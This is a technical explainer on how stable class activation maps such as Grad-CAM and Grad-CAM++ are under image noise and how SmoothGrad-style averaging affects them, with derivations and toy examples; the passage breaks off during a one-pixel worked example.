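# Stability of class activation maps under input variation, and the effect of SmoothGrad-style averaging

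## What a class activation map is and what it means for one to be stable

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image contributed to an image classifier's decision. If the classifier labels a photograph "hen", the map is bright over the regions that raised the score for "hen" and dark elsewhere. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique. Many variants followed, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which work on a wider range of networks. People use the maps to check whether a model relies on the object itself or on something that tends to appear beside it.

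A map that shifts when nothing important in the image has changed does that job poorly. A common claim is that ordinary maps get noisier as the input gets noisier, while maps from Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant that averages over several noisy copies of the image, stay steady. This claim is hard to judge because writers use both "input variation" and "stability" to mean several different things.

### From a photograph to a class score

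Suppose the photograph shows a hen in front of a tractor and measures 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 150,528 numbers. It turns them into one number for each class it can recognise.

A convolutional classifier does this with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, for instance 3 by 3 pixels across three colours, or 27 weights. The network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it and adds up the products. It then moves the block and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the image. The results, usually after a step that sets negative values to zero, form a grid of activations. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, and the grid a channel produces for an image is called its feature map.

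Later layers apply their filters to stacks of feature maps instead of colours. Between layers, pooling shrinks the grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that each pooling step roughly halves the height and width, and the next layer roughly doubles the number of channels. The network thus loses detail about position but gains detail about content. Filters in the first layer often detect edges and blobs, while a channel near the end may have high values only where the image shows something like a hen's comb.

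The last layer produces the class scores. The score S_c for class c, also known as the logit, can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a map can explain either a class's score or its probability. The choice matters somewhat, since the probability of "hen" also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

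The last concept needed is the gradient. The derivative of the hen score with respect to one pixel or activation is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. For example, if raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the derivative is 0.2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each pixel or, if the calculation starts from a later layer, one for each activation in that layer.

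### The original map

Zhou and colleagues used networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, so that 1,024 channels become 1,024 numbers. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class in question and adds up the results. Write A_k(x, y) for the activation of channel k at grid position (x, y), w_k^c for the weight that links channel k to class c, and N for the number of cells in the grid. Then

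S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/N) Σ_{x,y} A_k(x, y)

Both steps are sums, so their order makes no difference. Adding over the channels first, separately in each cell, gives the class activation map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · A_k(x, y)

The class score is the average of this map over the grid, so the original CAM splits the score exactly into one contribution per cell. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the linear layer's constant term to zero, so in their notation the score equals the sum of the map.

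To illustrate the arithmetic with a toy version of the farmyard photograph, suppose the last layer has a 2-by-2 grid and two channels. One channel has high values at red combs, and the other has high values at wheels. The weights for "hen" are 2 for combs and −1 for wheels, and the weights for "tractor" are −1 for combs and 3 for wheels.

| Cell | Combs, A_1 | Wheels, A_2 | Hen map, 2A_1 − A_2 | Tractor map, −A_1 + 3A_2 |
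|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The averages of the two feature maps, 1.5 and 1, give a hen score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which is also the average of the hen map. The tractor score is 1.5. If these were the only two classes, softmax would give "hen" a probability of about 62%. The two class maps come from the same activations but peak in opposite corners because each class has its own weights.

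The hen score uses each channel's average over four cells, so its derivative with respect to any comb activation is 2/4, or 0.5. Grad-CAM computes its channel weights from derivatives like this one, so it can work on networks without the special ending.

The main drawback of the original method was that it needed this special ending. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks, add new ones and retrain the result. They measured how often the top-ranked class was wrong on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. This error rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for the older AlexNet. Adding two extra convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

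### A coarse grid and a fine one

To display a CAM, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it in. The grid is often 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, and the smooth-looking heatmap is computed from 49 numbers.

A pixel-gradient map has no such limit, because it shows the derivative of the class score with respect to every input pixel, which is 50,176 positions for the same photograph. But it looks speckled. Birchfield describes such maps as noisy and says the coarser maps carry more information about the class. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds by drawing a box around the brightest region and checking it against the true position of the object. With five guesses per image, the pixel-gradient map on GoogLeNet failed on 50.6% of images and a 7-by-7 CAM failed on 49.3%. A CAM from their modified GoogLeNet, which has a 14-by-14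 grid, failed on 43.0%. The two networks differed in more than grid size, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse result to the coarser grid.

The problem is clearest with small objects. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of map on brain scans, with an 8-by-8 grid. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the scan on average, or 0.9 of a grid cell. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM++ map fell inside the tumour in 0.7% of cases.

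Coarseness can also affect stability. A broad blob can look much the same after a disturbance that would scramble a speckled map, whether or not the coarse map is the better explanation. *COSE*, a 2023 comparison of methods for making saliency maps (pictures that assign importance to parts of the input), found Grad-CAM the most consistent on average. It suggests this may be because CAM methods tend to mark larger areas.

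### Three ways in which an input can vary

The simplest input variation is random noise on a single image. A camera sensor in poor light adds a small random error to every pixel, and experimenters imitate this by adding random numbers, most often from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For the claim about Smooth Grad-CAM++, the relevant input variance is the variance of this noise. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) used Gaussian noise with variances from 0.0005 to 0.01. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.01 means a typical error of a tenth of the full range. Smoothing methods also add noise on purpose, but the amount is a separate quantity that the user chooses.

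Photographs also change in ordinary ways that have little to do with random noise, such as blur, JPEG compression and changes in lighting. Sarkar and colleagues include compression and motion blur in their tests, and *MACE* (2020), a paper on explaining classifiers through concepts, compares maps under changes of brightness, contrast and rotation. Medical images also vary with patient movement and radiation dose, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical images, includes both. If the hen is rotated by ten degrees, the heatmap should rotate with it, so a fair comparison requires rotating the map back first.

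The input can also vary in a quite different way, from one image to another of the same class. Several papers use "consistency" for agreement across such images. *Quantifying Explanation Consistency* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) proposes a score for whether a medical classifier applies the same spatial strategy to different patients with the same pathology, and *ConsensusXAI* measures agreement across samples of one class. In an earlier user study, *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021), participants rated how far the maps for several pictures of a bird highlighted the same parts of the bird.

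Maps of different images should differ, because the object can be in a different place in each image. The bird study accounted for this by assessing parts of the animal, so a bright patch that stays on the beak counts as consistent wherever the beak is in the frame. Medical scans have more similar layouts, but tumours still grow in different places. A method's maps could agree well between patients but change a lot under sensor noise, or the reverse. Most of the evidence about the stability of CAM-style maps comes from random noise and ordinary degradation of a single image, so it has little bearing on how maps vary across a class.

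### Stability, responsiveness, fidelity and faithfulness

Stability is how little a map changes when the input changes in a way that leaves the prediction the same. Terminology is inconsistent across papers. *Evaluating Explainability* treats "consistency", "stability" and "robustness" as names for one property. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) instead uses "stability" to mean how little the map changes when the network is trained on different data.

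The condition that the prediction stays the same can also be strict or lenient. Sarkar and colleagues first state it in terms of the predicted probability, but their procedure checks only whether the top class is unchanged. Under this lenient version, a classifier's confidence in "hen" can fall from 95% to 51%, and any movement of the map still counts against its stability. Some of that movement may accurately reflect the model's lower confidence.

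Responsiveness is how much a map changes when the prediction changes. In the toy example, suppose noise lowers the comb activation in the top left cell from 4 to 3. The hen score drops to 1.5 and the tractor score rises to 1.75, so the prediction changes to "tractor". If the map shows the winning class, its peak moves from the top left corner to the bottom right, as it should. If the map is fixed on "hen", its peak stays in the top left and falls from 8 to 6. The size of the measured change therefore depends partly on whether the map follows the winning class or stays with the original one.

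Fidelity is how close a smoothed map is to the unsmoothed map of the same image, so it applies only to smoothed maps. Ye and Farnia studied SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image, and they measure the loss of fidelity as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. High fidelity alone doesn't make a smoothing method good, because a method that adds no noise has perfect fidelity but leaves the map unchanged. Other authors use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, which can cause confusion.

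Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, and a faithful map may look wrong to a human. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the corner of every automobile picture in the training set. The network learned the square, and its accuracy was 98% on test pictures with the square and 63% on pictures without it. On pictures with the square, the Grad-CAM peak correctly fell inside it every time, although the corner contained no part of a car. When the square was absent, the peak still fell in that corner on 92% of the pictures. Birchfield takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM is good at exposing shortcuts, although it also means that the map peaked where the square was missing.

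A map can easily be stable without being faithful. A program that painted the same blob in the middle of every picture would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the model. Eigen-CAM, a method in real use, is a less extreme case. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, build the map from principal components of the feature maps, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the activations, without using a class score or gradient. They count it a strength that the map is robust to classification errors made in the network's final layers, but for the same reason the map cannot show why the network chose one class over another, and for the farmyard photograph it would be identical for the hen and the tractor.

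Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of a brain-tumour classifier's final classifying layer with random values and compared the maps from before and after on 60 scans. The rank correlation was 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 1.000 for Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM's maps were bound to stay the same, even though the network could no longer classify anything, because they depend only on feature maps that the network computes before the randomised layer. Changes to the image, however, can alter those feature maps. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Eigen-CAM heatmaps of mammograms fluctuated noticeably under altered conditions even though the classifier's accuracy stayed steady.

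## How a change in the input reaches the heatmap

A disturbance in the pixels passes through several calculations before it shows in a heatmap, and each of them can shrink it, enlarge it or move it somewhere else. Eshghi and colleagues write the form that CAM-style maps have in common as

L_c(x, y) = h( Σ_k α_k^c · A_k(x, y) )

where α_k^c is the weight of channel k for class c and h is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Software then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Noise can enter through the feature maps, the channel weights or the choice of class. How much each route matters depends on both the method and the network.

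### From pixels to feature maps

Suppose noise adds an independent random error to every pixel value, with standard deviation s (roughly the typical size of an error) and therefore variance s². A first-layer filter outputs a weighted sum of 27 pixel values, so the variance of its error is s² times the sum of the squared weights. If s is 0.1, a filter that averages its patch, with 27 weights of 1/27, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02. A filter that detects vertical edges, with nine weights of 1/9 on the left of the patch and nine of −1/9 on the right, reduces it to about 0.05. The edge filter should output zero on a patch of plain sky, so any other output there is noise.

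Later layers do the same with sums over many channels. By the last convolutional layer, each activation depends on a large part of the photograph, and two channels at the same grid position depend on mostly the same pixels. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated, which affects how much noise remains in the heatmap after the channels are summed.

### The variance of a map with fixed weights

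The original CAM multiplies the feature maps by weights that stay the same once training is over, so noise in the image can reach the map only through the feature maps. Take one grid position, and write A for the list of all the channels' activations there and w for the list of their weights. The value of the map is

M = Σ_k w_k A_k = wᵀA

For small errors, each activation changes roughly in proportion to the errors in the pixels. Let J be the table of these rates of change, with one row for each channel and one column for each pixel value. If ε is the list of pixel errors, the activations change by about Jε. Since the pixel errors are independent and have variance s², the activations have the covariance matrix

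Cov(A) ≈ s² J Jᵀ

The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each channel. The other entries hold the covariances, which measure how far the errors of two channels move together. The variance of the map follows:

Var(M) = wᵀ Cov(A) w ≈ s² · wᵀ J Jᵀ w = s² · |Jᵀw|²

The last factor is the squared length of Jᵀw, the gradient of the map value with respect to the pixels. It doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so the variance of the map grows in proportion to the input variance, and its standard deviation in proportion to s. Over the twentyfold range of input variances that Sarkar and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the map should rise by a factor of about 4.5.

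This derivation supports part of the claim that plain maps get noisier as the input does. The only property of CAM it uses is that the map changes smoothly with the pixels. A map averaged over noisy copies of the input therefore follows the same law with a different constant, if we ignore the randomness of the copies. When the input noise is small, averaging can slow the growth of noise in the map but can't eliminate it.

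### Channels that cancel

Suppose only two channels matter at some position. Their weights are 1 and −0.8 and their activations are 5 and 4, so the map value is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. Noise gives each activation an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the map value is

1² × 0.25 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.41

and its standard deviation is about 0.64, or 36% of the value. The activations themselves are uncertain by only 10% and 12.5%. With a second weight of +0.8 the map value would be 8.2 and the standard deviation would still be 0.64, which is 8% of the value. Opposite signs make the values cancel, but the independent errors add up as before, because squaring removes the sign of the weight.

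A map is thus fragile at locations with strong evidence both for and against a class. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the value of 1.8 falls below zero in about 0.25% of trials. Doubling the noise in the activations raises this to about 8%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance becomes 0.41 − 0.4ρ. With ρ = 0.5 the standard deviation falls to 0.46, and if the two channels always err together by the same amount it falls to 0.1, because the errors cancel as the values do. Two channels that respond to the same pixels in the same way can therefore have opposite weights without adding much noise to the map. If their errors tend to have opposite signs, the map is noisier than it would be with independent errors.

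ReLU is one place where this first-order account fails. If a channel's sum before ReLU is slightly negative, the activation and its derivatives are zero, so the formula gives zero variance, even though noise will sometimes push the sum above zero. When the sum is exactly zero and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the activation after ReLU averages 0.2. Noise therefore shifts the average map as well as adding variance, because inactive channels begin to contribute.

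Larger noise can also change which value a max-pooling block selects, or destroy a pattern. Once a hen's comb is unrecognisable, a channel that responds to combs may stay near zero, and more noise may then make its output steadier. The proportional growth is therefore predicted only for small noise.

### Grad-CAM and its movable weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the trained weight of the original method with an average of derivatives:

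α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} ∂S_c / ∂A_k(x, y)

L_c(x, y) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · A_k(x, y) )

The activations A_k always move with the input. The weights α_k^c may move as well, and to first order the weighted sum at one position then changes by

Σ_k ( α_k^c · δA_k + A_k · δα_k^c )

where δ marks a small change. The second term can be large, because the full activation multiplies the error in the weight. In the two-channel example, independent errors in the weights with a standard deviation of only 0.1 add (25 + 16) × 0.01 = 0.41 to the variance. That is as much as the errors of 0.5 in the activations contributed, and the standard deviation rises from 0.64 to about 0.91.

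An error in a feature map can affect just one cell of the heatmap. An error in a weight adds or subtracts a faint copy of a whole feature map, so it makes entire regions brighter or darker and cannot by itself produce speckle.

### Networks in which the gradient never changes

In some networks the weights don't move at all. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use in tests of these maps, has the ending that the original CAM needs: global average pooling and then one linear layer. Its class score is therefore a weighted sum of channel averages, plus a constant, and the derivative with respect to any one activation is

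∂S_c / ∂A_k(x, y) = w_k^c / N

The derivative of the class score with respect to an activation does not depend on the activations, so it is the same at every position and for every image, clean or noisy. Its average over positions is w_k^c/N, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum is the CAM divided by N. Rescaling removes the factor of 1/N, and the only remaining difference is Grad-CAM's ReLU.

Selvaraju and colleagues prove this to show that Grad-CAM generalises CAM. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks to which the result applies. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) gives a similar proof that covers ResNet-101 and Inception v3.

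The result has two conditions. The feature maps must be the ones that enter the pooling step, which in ResNet-50 are the output of the last block after its final ReLU. A derivative taken further back passes through that ReLU and depends on the image again. The score must also be the logit. The derivative of the softmax probability is

∂P_c / ∂A_k(x, y) = (P_c / N) · ( w_k^c − Σ_j P_j w_k^j )

which changes as the probabilities change. It is still the same at every position, so even here the gradient cannot add speckle.

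In ResNet-50, the gradient at the usual layer is uniform across the grid, whether the score is the logit or the probability, so background noise in a Grad-CAM map from that layer must come from the feature maps. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) report their main results in *Fusion-CAM* on ResNet-50, but they give a different and common explanation for the noise. They write that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, amplifies high-frequency noise and so causes false activations in the background. This explanation is more plausible for earlier layers, where Eshghi and colleagues also say that gradients can become noisy. *Fusion-CAM* removes the lowest values from the Grad-CAM map before combining it with another map, which may still help because this step works on the finished map whatever the source of the noise.

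### Fully connected layers and switching gradients

VGG-16, an older network, instead passes the 14-by-14 feature maps from its last convolutional layer through max pooling and then three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) uses that convolutional layer for its examples, so the gradient in them does vary with the input.

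Selvaraju and colleagues describe the gradient as a product of weight matrices and the derivatives of activation functions. The weight matrices stay the same for every image, so any change in the gradient comes from the derivatives. The derivative of ReLU is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so each hidden unit either passes the gradient on or blocks it. Suppose a unit with an input of 0.1 adds twice its output to the hen score. If noise lowers the input to −0.1, the unit's contribution to the gradient drops from 2 to 0.

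The gradient stays exactly the same unless noise turns a ReLU on or off or changes which value a max-pooling layer selects, in which case it jumps. VGG-16 has 4,096 units in each of its two hidden fully connected layers, so one such change usually matters little, but moderate noise can cause many at once. Selvaraju and colleagues call the Grad-CAM weight a partial linearisation of the later part of the network, meaning that it describes how that part behaves around one input. A noisy copy of the input may lie in a region where the network behaves differently.

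### What averaging over positions does

Averaging the derivatives over the grid gives Grad-CAM some protection against this. If the errors at N positions were independent, averaging would divide their standard deviation by the square root of N, or by 14 on a 14-by-14 grid. In practice the errors are partly correlated, because a single unit turning on or off in a fully connected layer changes the gradient at many positions. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of positions, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to about a third of its original value.

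The benefit of summing gradients over positions is clearest with max pooling. In VGG-16, the max-pooling layer after the last convolutional layer keeps the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block, and only that cell receives a gradient. When the two largest activations in a block are almost equal, a little noise can change which is larger. The gradient then moves from one position to the other, but the sum over both positions, and so the Grad-CAM weight, stays the same.

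Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the maximum of the derivatives instead of their average. The error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 59.96%, and they suggested that the maximum is less robust to noise. This result is weak support for that explanation because the increase was small and the test involved no added noise.

Averaging also discards information. A feature can count for a class in one part of the image and against it in another, but Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by the derivative at its own position:

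L_c(x, y) = Σ_k ( ∂S_c / ∂A_k(x, y) ) · A_k(x, y)

In a network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution to the score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin tested two such networks without average pooling, and Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact ones for all 20 object classes. When crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be larger and rounder for most classes. These broader highlights may be less sensitive to small shifts, but they include some places that did not raise the score.

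### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ changes the weights in two ways. It drops negative derivatives before adding them up, and it gives each position its own coefficient. As Omeiza and colleagues restate the method, the weight of a channel is

w_k^c = Σ_{x,y} a_k(x, y) · ReLU( ∂Y_c / ∂A_k(x, y) )

with the coefficient

a_k(x, y) = D₂ / ( 2D₂ + T_k · D₃ )

Here D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of Y_c with respect to A_k(x, y), and T_k is the sum of all activations in channel k. These weights replace α_k^c in the Grad-CAM map.

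If Y_c were the logit, the formula would fail for most classifiers. A network built from ReLU and max pooling is linear between switches, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the coefficient would be 0/0. The usual remedy is to set Y_c = exp(S_c). Writing g for the first derivative of the logit at one position, this gives D₂ = exp(S_c) · g² and D₃ = exp(S_c) · g³, and the coefficient simplifies to

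a_k(x, y) = 1 / ( 2 + g · T_k )

Three terms in the weight can now change with the input. The derivative g varies in VGG-16, as it does for Grad-CAM. The total activation T_k varies in every network. The first derivative of Y_c also contains the factor exp(S_c), which varies with the input. This factor is the same for all channels, so rescaling removes it.

In ResNet-50, where g is always w_k^c/N, the weight reduces, apart from that common factor, to

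ReLU(w_k^c) / ( 2 + w_k^c · F_k )

where F_k is the average activation of channel k. So Grad-CAM++ has weights that depend on the image even where those of Grad-CAM are constant. If noise raises a whole channel, its weight falls, which offsets part of the rise. Channels with negative weights disappear, and with them the cancellation that made the two-channel example fragile.

In the toy farmyard photograph, the weights for "hen" were 2 for combs and −1 for wheels, and the average activations were 1.5 and 1. Grad-CAM++ gives the combs a weight of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 and the wheels a weight of 0. The wheel in the bottom left cell no longer lowers that cell's value for "hen", which is 0.5 after rescaling, compared with 0.375 for Grad-CAM.

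In VGG-16, dropping negative derivatives can also give a positive weight to a channel that has no consistent effect on the score. Suppose noise produces derivatives of 0.3 and −0.3 at two positions. Grad-CAM averages them to zero, but Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive one, so the channel's weight is positive. Grad-CAM++ thus avoids cancellation between channels but loses some of the noise reduction from cancellation between positions. The formulas alone don't show which effect is larger.

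### Other ways to set the weights

Apart from HiResCAM, four variants appear often in comparisons:

- XGrad-CAM averages the derivatives of a channel but gives more weight to positions where the channel is active. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024) summarises this as scaling the gradients by the normalised activations.
- Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero and bases the weight on how much the class score falls.
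- Score-CAM enlarges a feature map, uses it to mask the image, and takes the class score of the masked image as the weight.
- Eigen-CAM, the class-blind method of Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, projects the activations onto their first principal component.

Several of these rules give the same map in a network like ResNet-50. XGrad-CAM takes a weighted average of derivatives that are all equal, so the result is again w_k^c/N. Ablation-CAM removes channel k and divides the drop in score by the channel's total activation. The drop is w_k^c times the channel's average activation, so the result is also w_k^c/N. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves that CAM, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map in such networks, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM. These methods should therefore be equally stable on ResNet-50 at this layer, apart from differences in implementation.

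Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, but input noise still changes its weights because it affects both the mask and the masked image. Eigen-CAM recomputes its principal component for every image. If the two leading patterns in the activations are about equally strong, a small change in the input can switch which one comes first, and the map may then change abruptly.

### From the weighted sum to the picture

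The weighted sum next passes through ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and leaving it out raised their localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. An error in a negative cell therefore affects the heatmap only if it makes the cell positive. A cell with a true value of −0.5 and a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.64 is positive in about 22% of noisy images.

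Rescaling comes next, usually by dividing every cell by the largest value in the map. It ties all the cells together, so that a change in one of them can alter the whole picture. In the toy photograph, take again the noise that lowers the top left comb activation from 4 to 3, with the map fixed on "hen":

| Cell | Hen map before | Displayed before | Hen map after | Displayed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
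| Top left | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Top right | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The only cell that changed looks the same, while the unchanged bottom left cell looks a third brighter. On a larger grid, a fall in the peak brightens every other positive cell, and a single spurious spike darkens them all. This also affects measurements that use a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around cells above 15% of the maximum. A cell with a value of 1 is below that threshold when the peak is 8 and above it when the peak is 6.

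Rescaling also magnifies noise in weak maps. An error of 0.1 is barely visible if the map's peak is 8, but takes up half the brightness range if the peak is 0.2. Both maps reach full brightness somewhere, so the viewer can't tell which one is based on stronger evidence.

The last step enlarges the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which makes each heatmap pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid cells, at most four. When a 7-by-7 grid is stretched to 224 by 224 pixels, an error in one cell becomes a soft patch of up to 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture.

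### When the explained class switches

All these effects are described for a map that is always computed for the same class. Software usually defaults to the predicted class instead. When the prediction changes, the map then switches abruptly to another set of weights and can change completely, even if the activations have barely changed.

In the toy photograph, the switch is sudden. Lowering the top left comb activation by d reduces the hen score to 2 − 0.5d and raises the tractor score to 1.5 + 0.25d, so the two are equal when d is about 0.67. As d passes that value, the bottom right of the displayed map changes abruptly from dark to the map's peak.

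The first-order variance does not capture this jump, because it describes only small changes in the map of one class. The jump is more likely when the gap between the two highest class scores is small relative to the noise in that gap, so the risk is greatest for images that are already ambiguous to the classifier. Fixing the class in advance removes the jump, but some of the maps will then explain a class the network no longer predicts.

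## How averaging over noisy copies works

Noise can make a gradient jump by switching units on and off, so one remedy is to average the gradient over many slightly different noisy copies of the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced this for pixel-gradient maps, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ later applied it to derivatives taken at a convolutional layer. The pixel-gradient case is simpler to analyse because, with enough copies, the averaged map is the exact gradient of a slightly different function.

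### The procedure and the reason for it

To explain the score S_c of an image x, SmoothGrad takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise scale σ and a sample count n.
2. Make n copies of the image, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each.
3. Compute the gradient of S_c with respect to the pixels for each copy, always for the same class c.
4. Average the n gradients pixel by pixel.

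If M_c(x) = ∂S_c/∂x is the raw gradient and ε_i is the noise in copy i, the result is

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i)

The network needs no changes, but the map takes n times as long to compute.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in raw gradients comes from meaningless local variation. They added one sample of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to an image and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The two end images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even compared with the largest derivative in the image. They concluded that the gradient at any one point is less meaningful than a local average of gradients.

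They present this as a conjecture, noting that the scattered pixels might matter to the network and that averaging might sharpen maps for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others.

Smilkov and colleagues advise setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and n to about 50, since they saw little change in the maps beyond that number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 equals the strongest image noise that Sarkar and colleagues tested. It is also at least ten times the noise Smilkov and colleagues used to demonstrate the fluctuations, so the average covers a much wider neighbourhood than their demonstration did. They chose these settings by eye and found that the best σ depends on the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with a σ of 5–20% and an n of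 about 50.

### The gradient of a blurred score

Suppose n is so large that chance plays no part. Define a new score as the average of the old one over all noisy versions of the image:

S̃_c(x) = E[ S_c(x + ε) ]

Here E stands for the average over the noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∂S̃_c/∂x = E[ ∂S_c/∂x (x + ε) ]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with unlimited noisy copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state this identity for any score whose gradient does not grow too fast, including the scores of ReLU networks.

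The new score is the old one blurred by a Gaussian across possible images. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's derivative across the noisy copies without mixing in the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, so its map can keep fine detail that a blurred heatmap would lose.

This also means that the map describes the blurred score exactly but the original score only approximately. For this reason, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that smoothing may make a map clearer but less faithful.

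The identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs until they are averaged. On ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give derivatives of opposite sign. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't affect the identity, but taking it for each copy first gives a different map, because positive and negative values can no longer cancel. Sarpong and Commey point out that this map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Yet their formula for SmoothGrad puts the absolute value inside the average, so two papers that use the name may have computed different maps.

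### A limit on how fast the blurred gradient can change

If the length of the raw gradient never exceeds L, the blurred gradient provably cannot jump between nearly identical images, although the raw gradient still can.

Take two images x and y a distance r apart, where r is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The blurred gradients at x and y are averages of the same raw gradients, but with weights from two Gaussians, one centred on x and the other on y. Where the Gaussians overlap, the weights cancel. The difference between the two averages is therefore at most L times the total mismatch between the weights:

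|∇S̃_c(x) − ∇S̃_c(y)| ≤ L ∫ |μ(z − x) − μ(z − y)| dz

where μ is the density of the noise. Only the part of the noise that lies along the line from x to y affects the mismatch, so it reduces to a calculation with a single Gaussian variable W of standard deviation σ. It equals twice the probability that W lies between −r/2 and r/2. The density of W is never higher than 1/(σ√(2π)), so this probability is at most r/(σ√(2π)), and

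|∇S̃_c(x) − ∇S̃_c(y)| ≤ 2L r / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.8 L r / σ

The derivation comes from *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011). The paper is about convex functions, and class scores aren't convex, but this part of the proof uses only the limit on the gradient's length. The bound can't be improved in general, because the score L|x| reaches it. The slope of that score jumps from −L to L at zero, and blurring turns the jump into a ramp with a maximum slope of 0.8L/σ.

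For photographs, the bound is useful only when the noise is very small. Blurring never makes the gradient longer than L, so two blurred gradients can't differ by more than 2L, and the bound adds information only when r is less than about 2.5σ. Independent noise of standard deviation s on 150,528 pixel values moves the image a distance of about 388s. With σ = 0.15, the bound is therefore informative only if s is below about 0.001, or a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The bound does not prove that blurring steadies a map against visible noise, though blurring may well do so because random noise rarely changes the image in the worst direction.

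### A worked example with one pixel

Take a model with a single pixel value x and the score

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(400x)

The score is nearly equal to x, since the wobble never moves it by more than 0.01. The slope is a different matter:

f′(x) = 1 + 4 cos(400x)

The slope swings between −3 and 5, and a change in x of 0.008, about two brightness steps, can move it from one extreme to the other. Someone explaining the score from the raw slope might conclude that brightening the pixel strongly raises the score or strongly lowers it.

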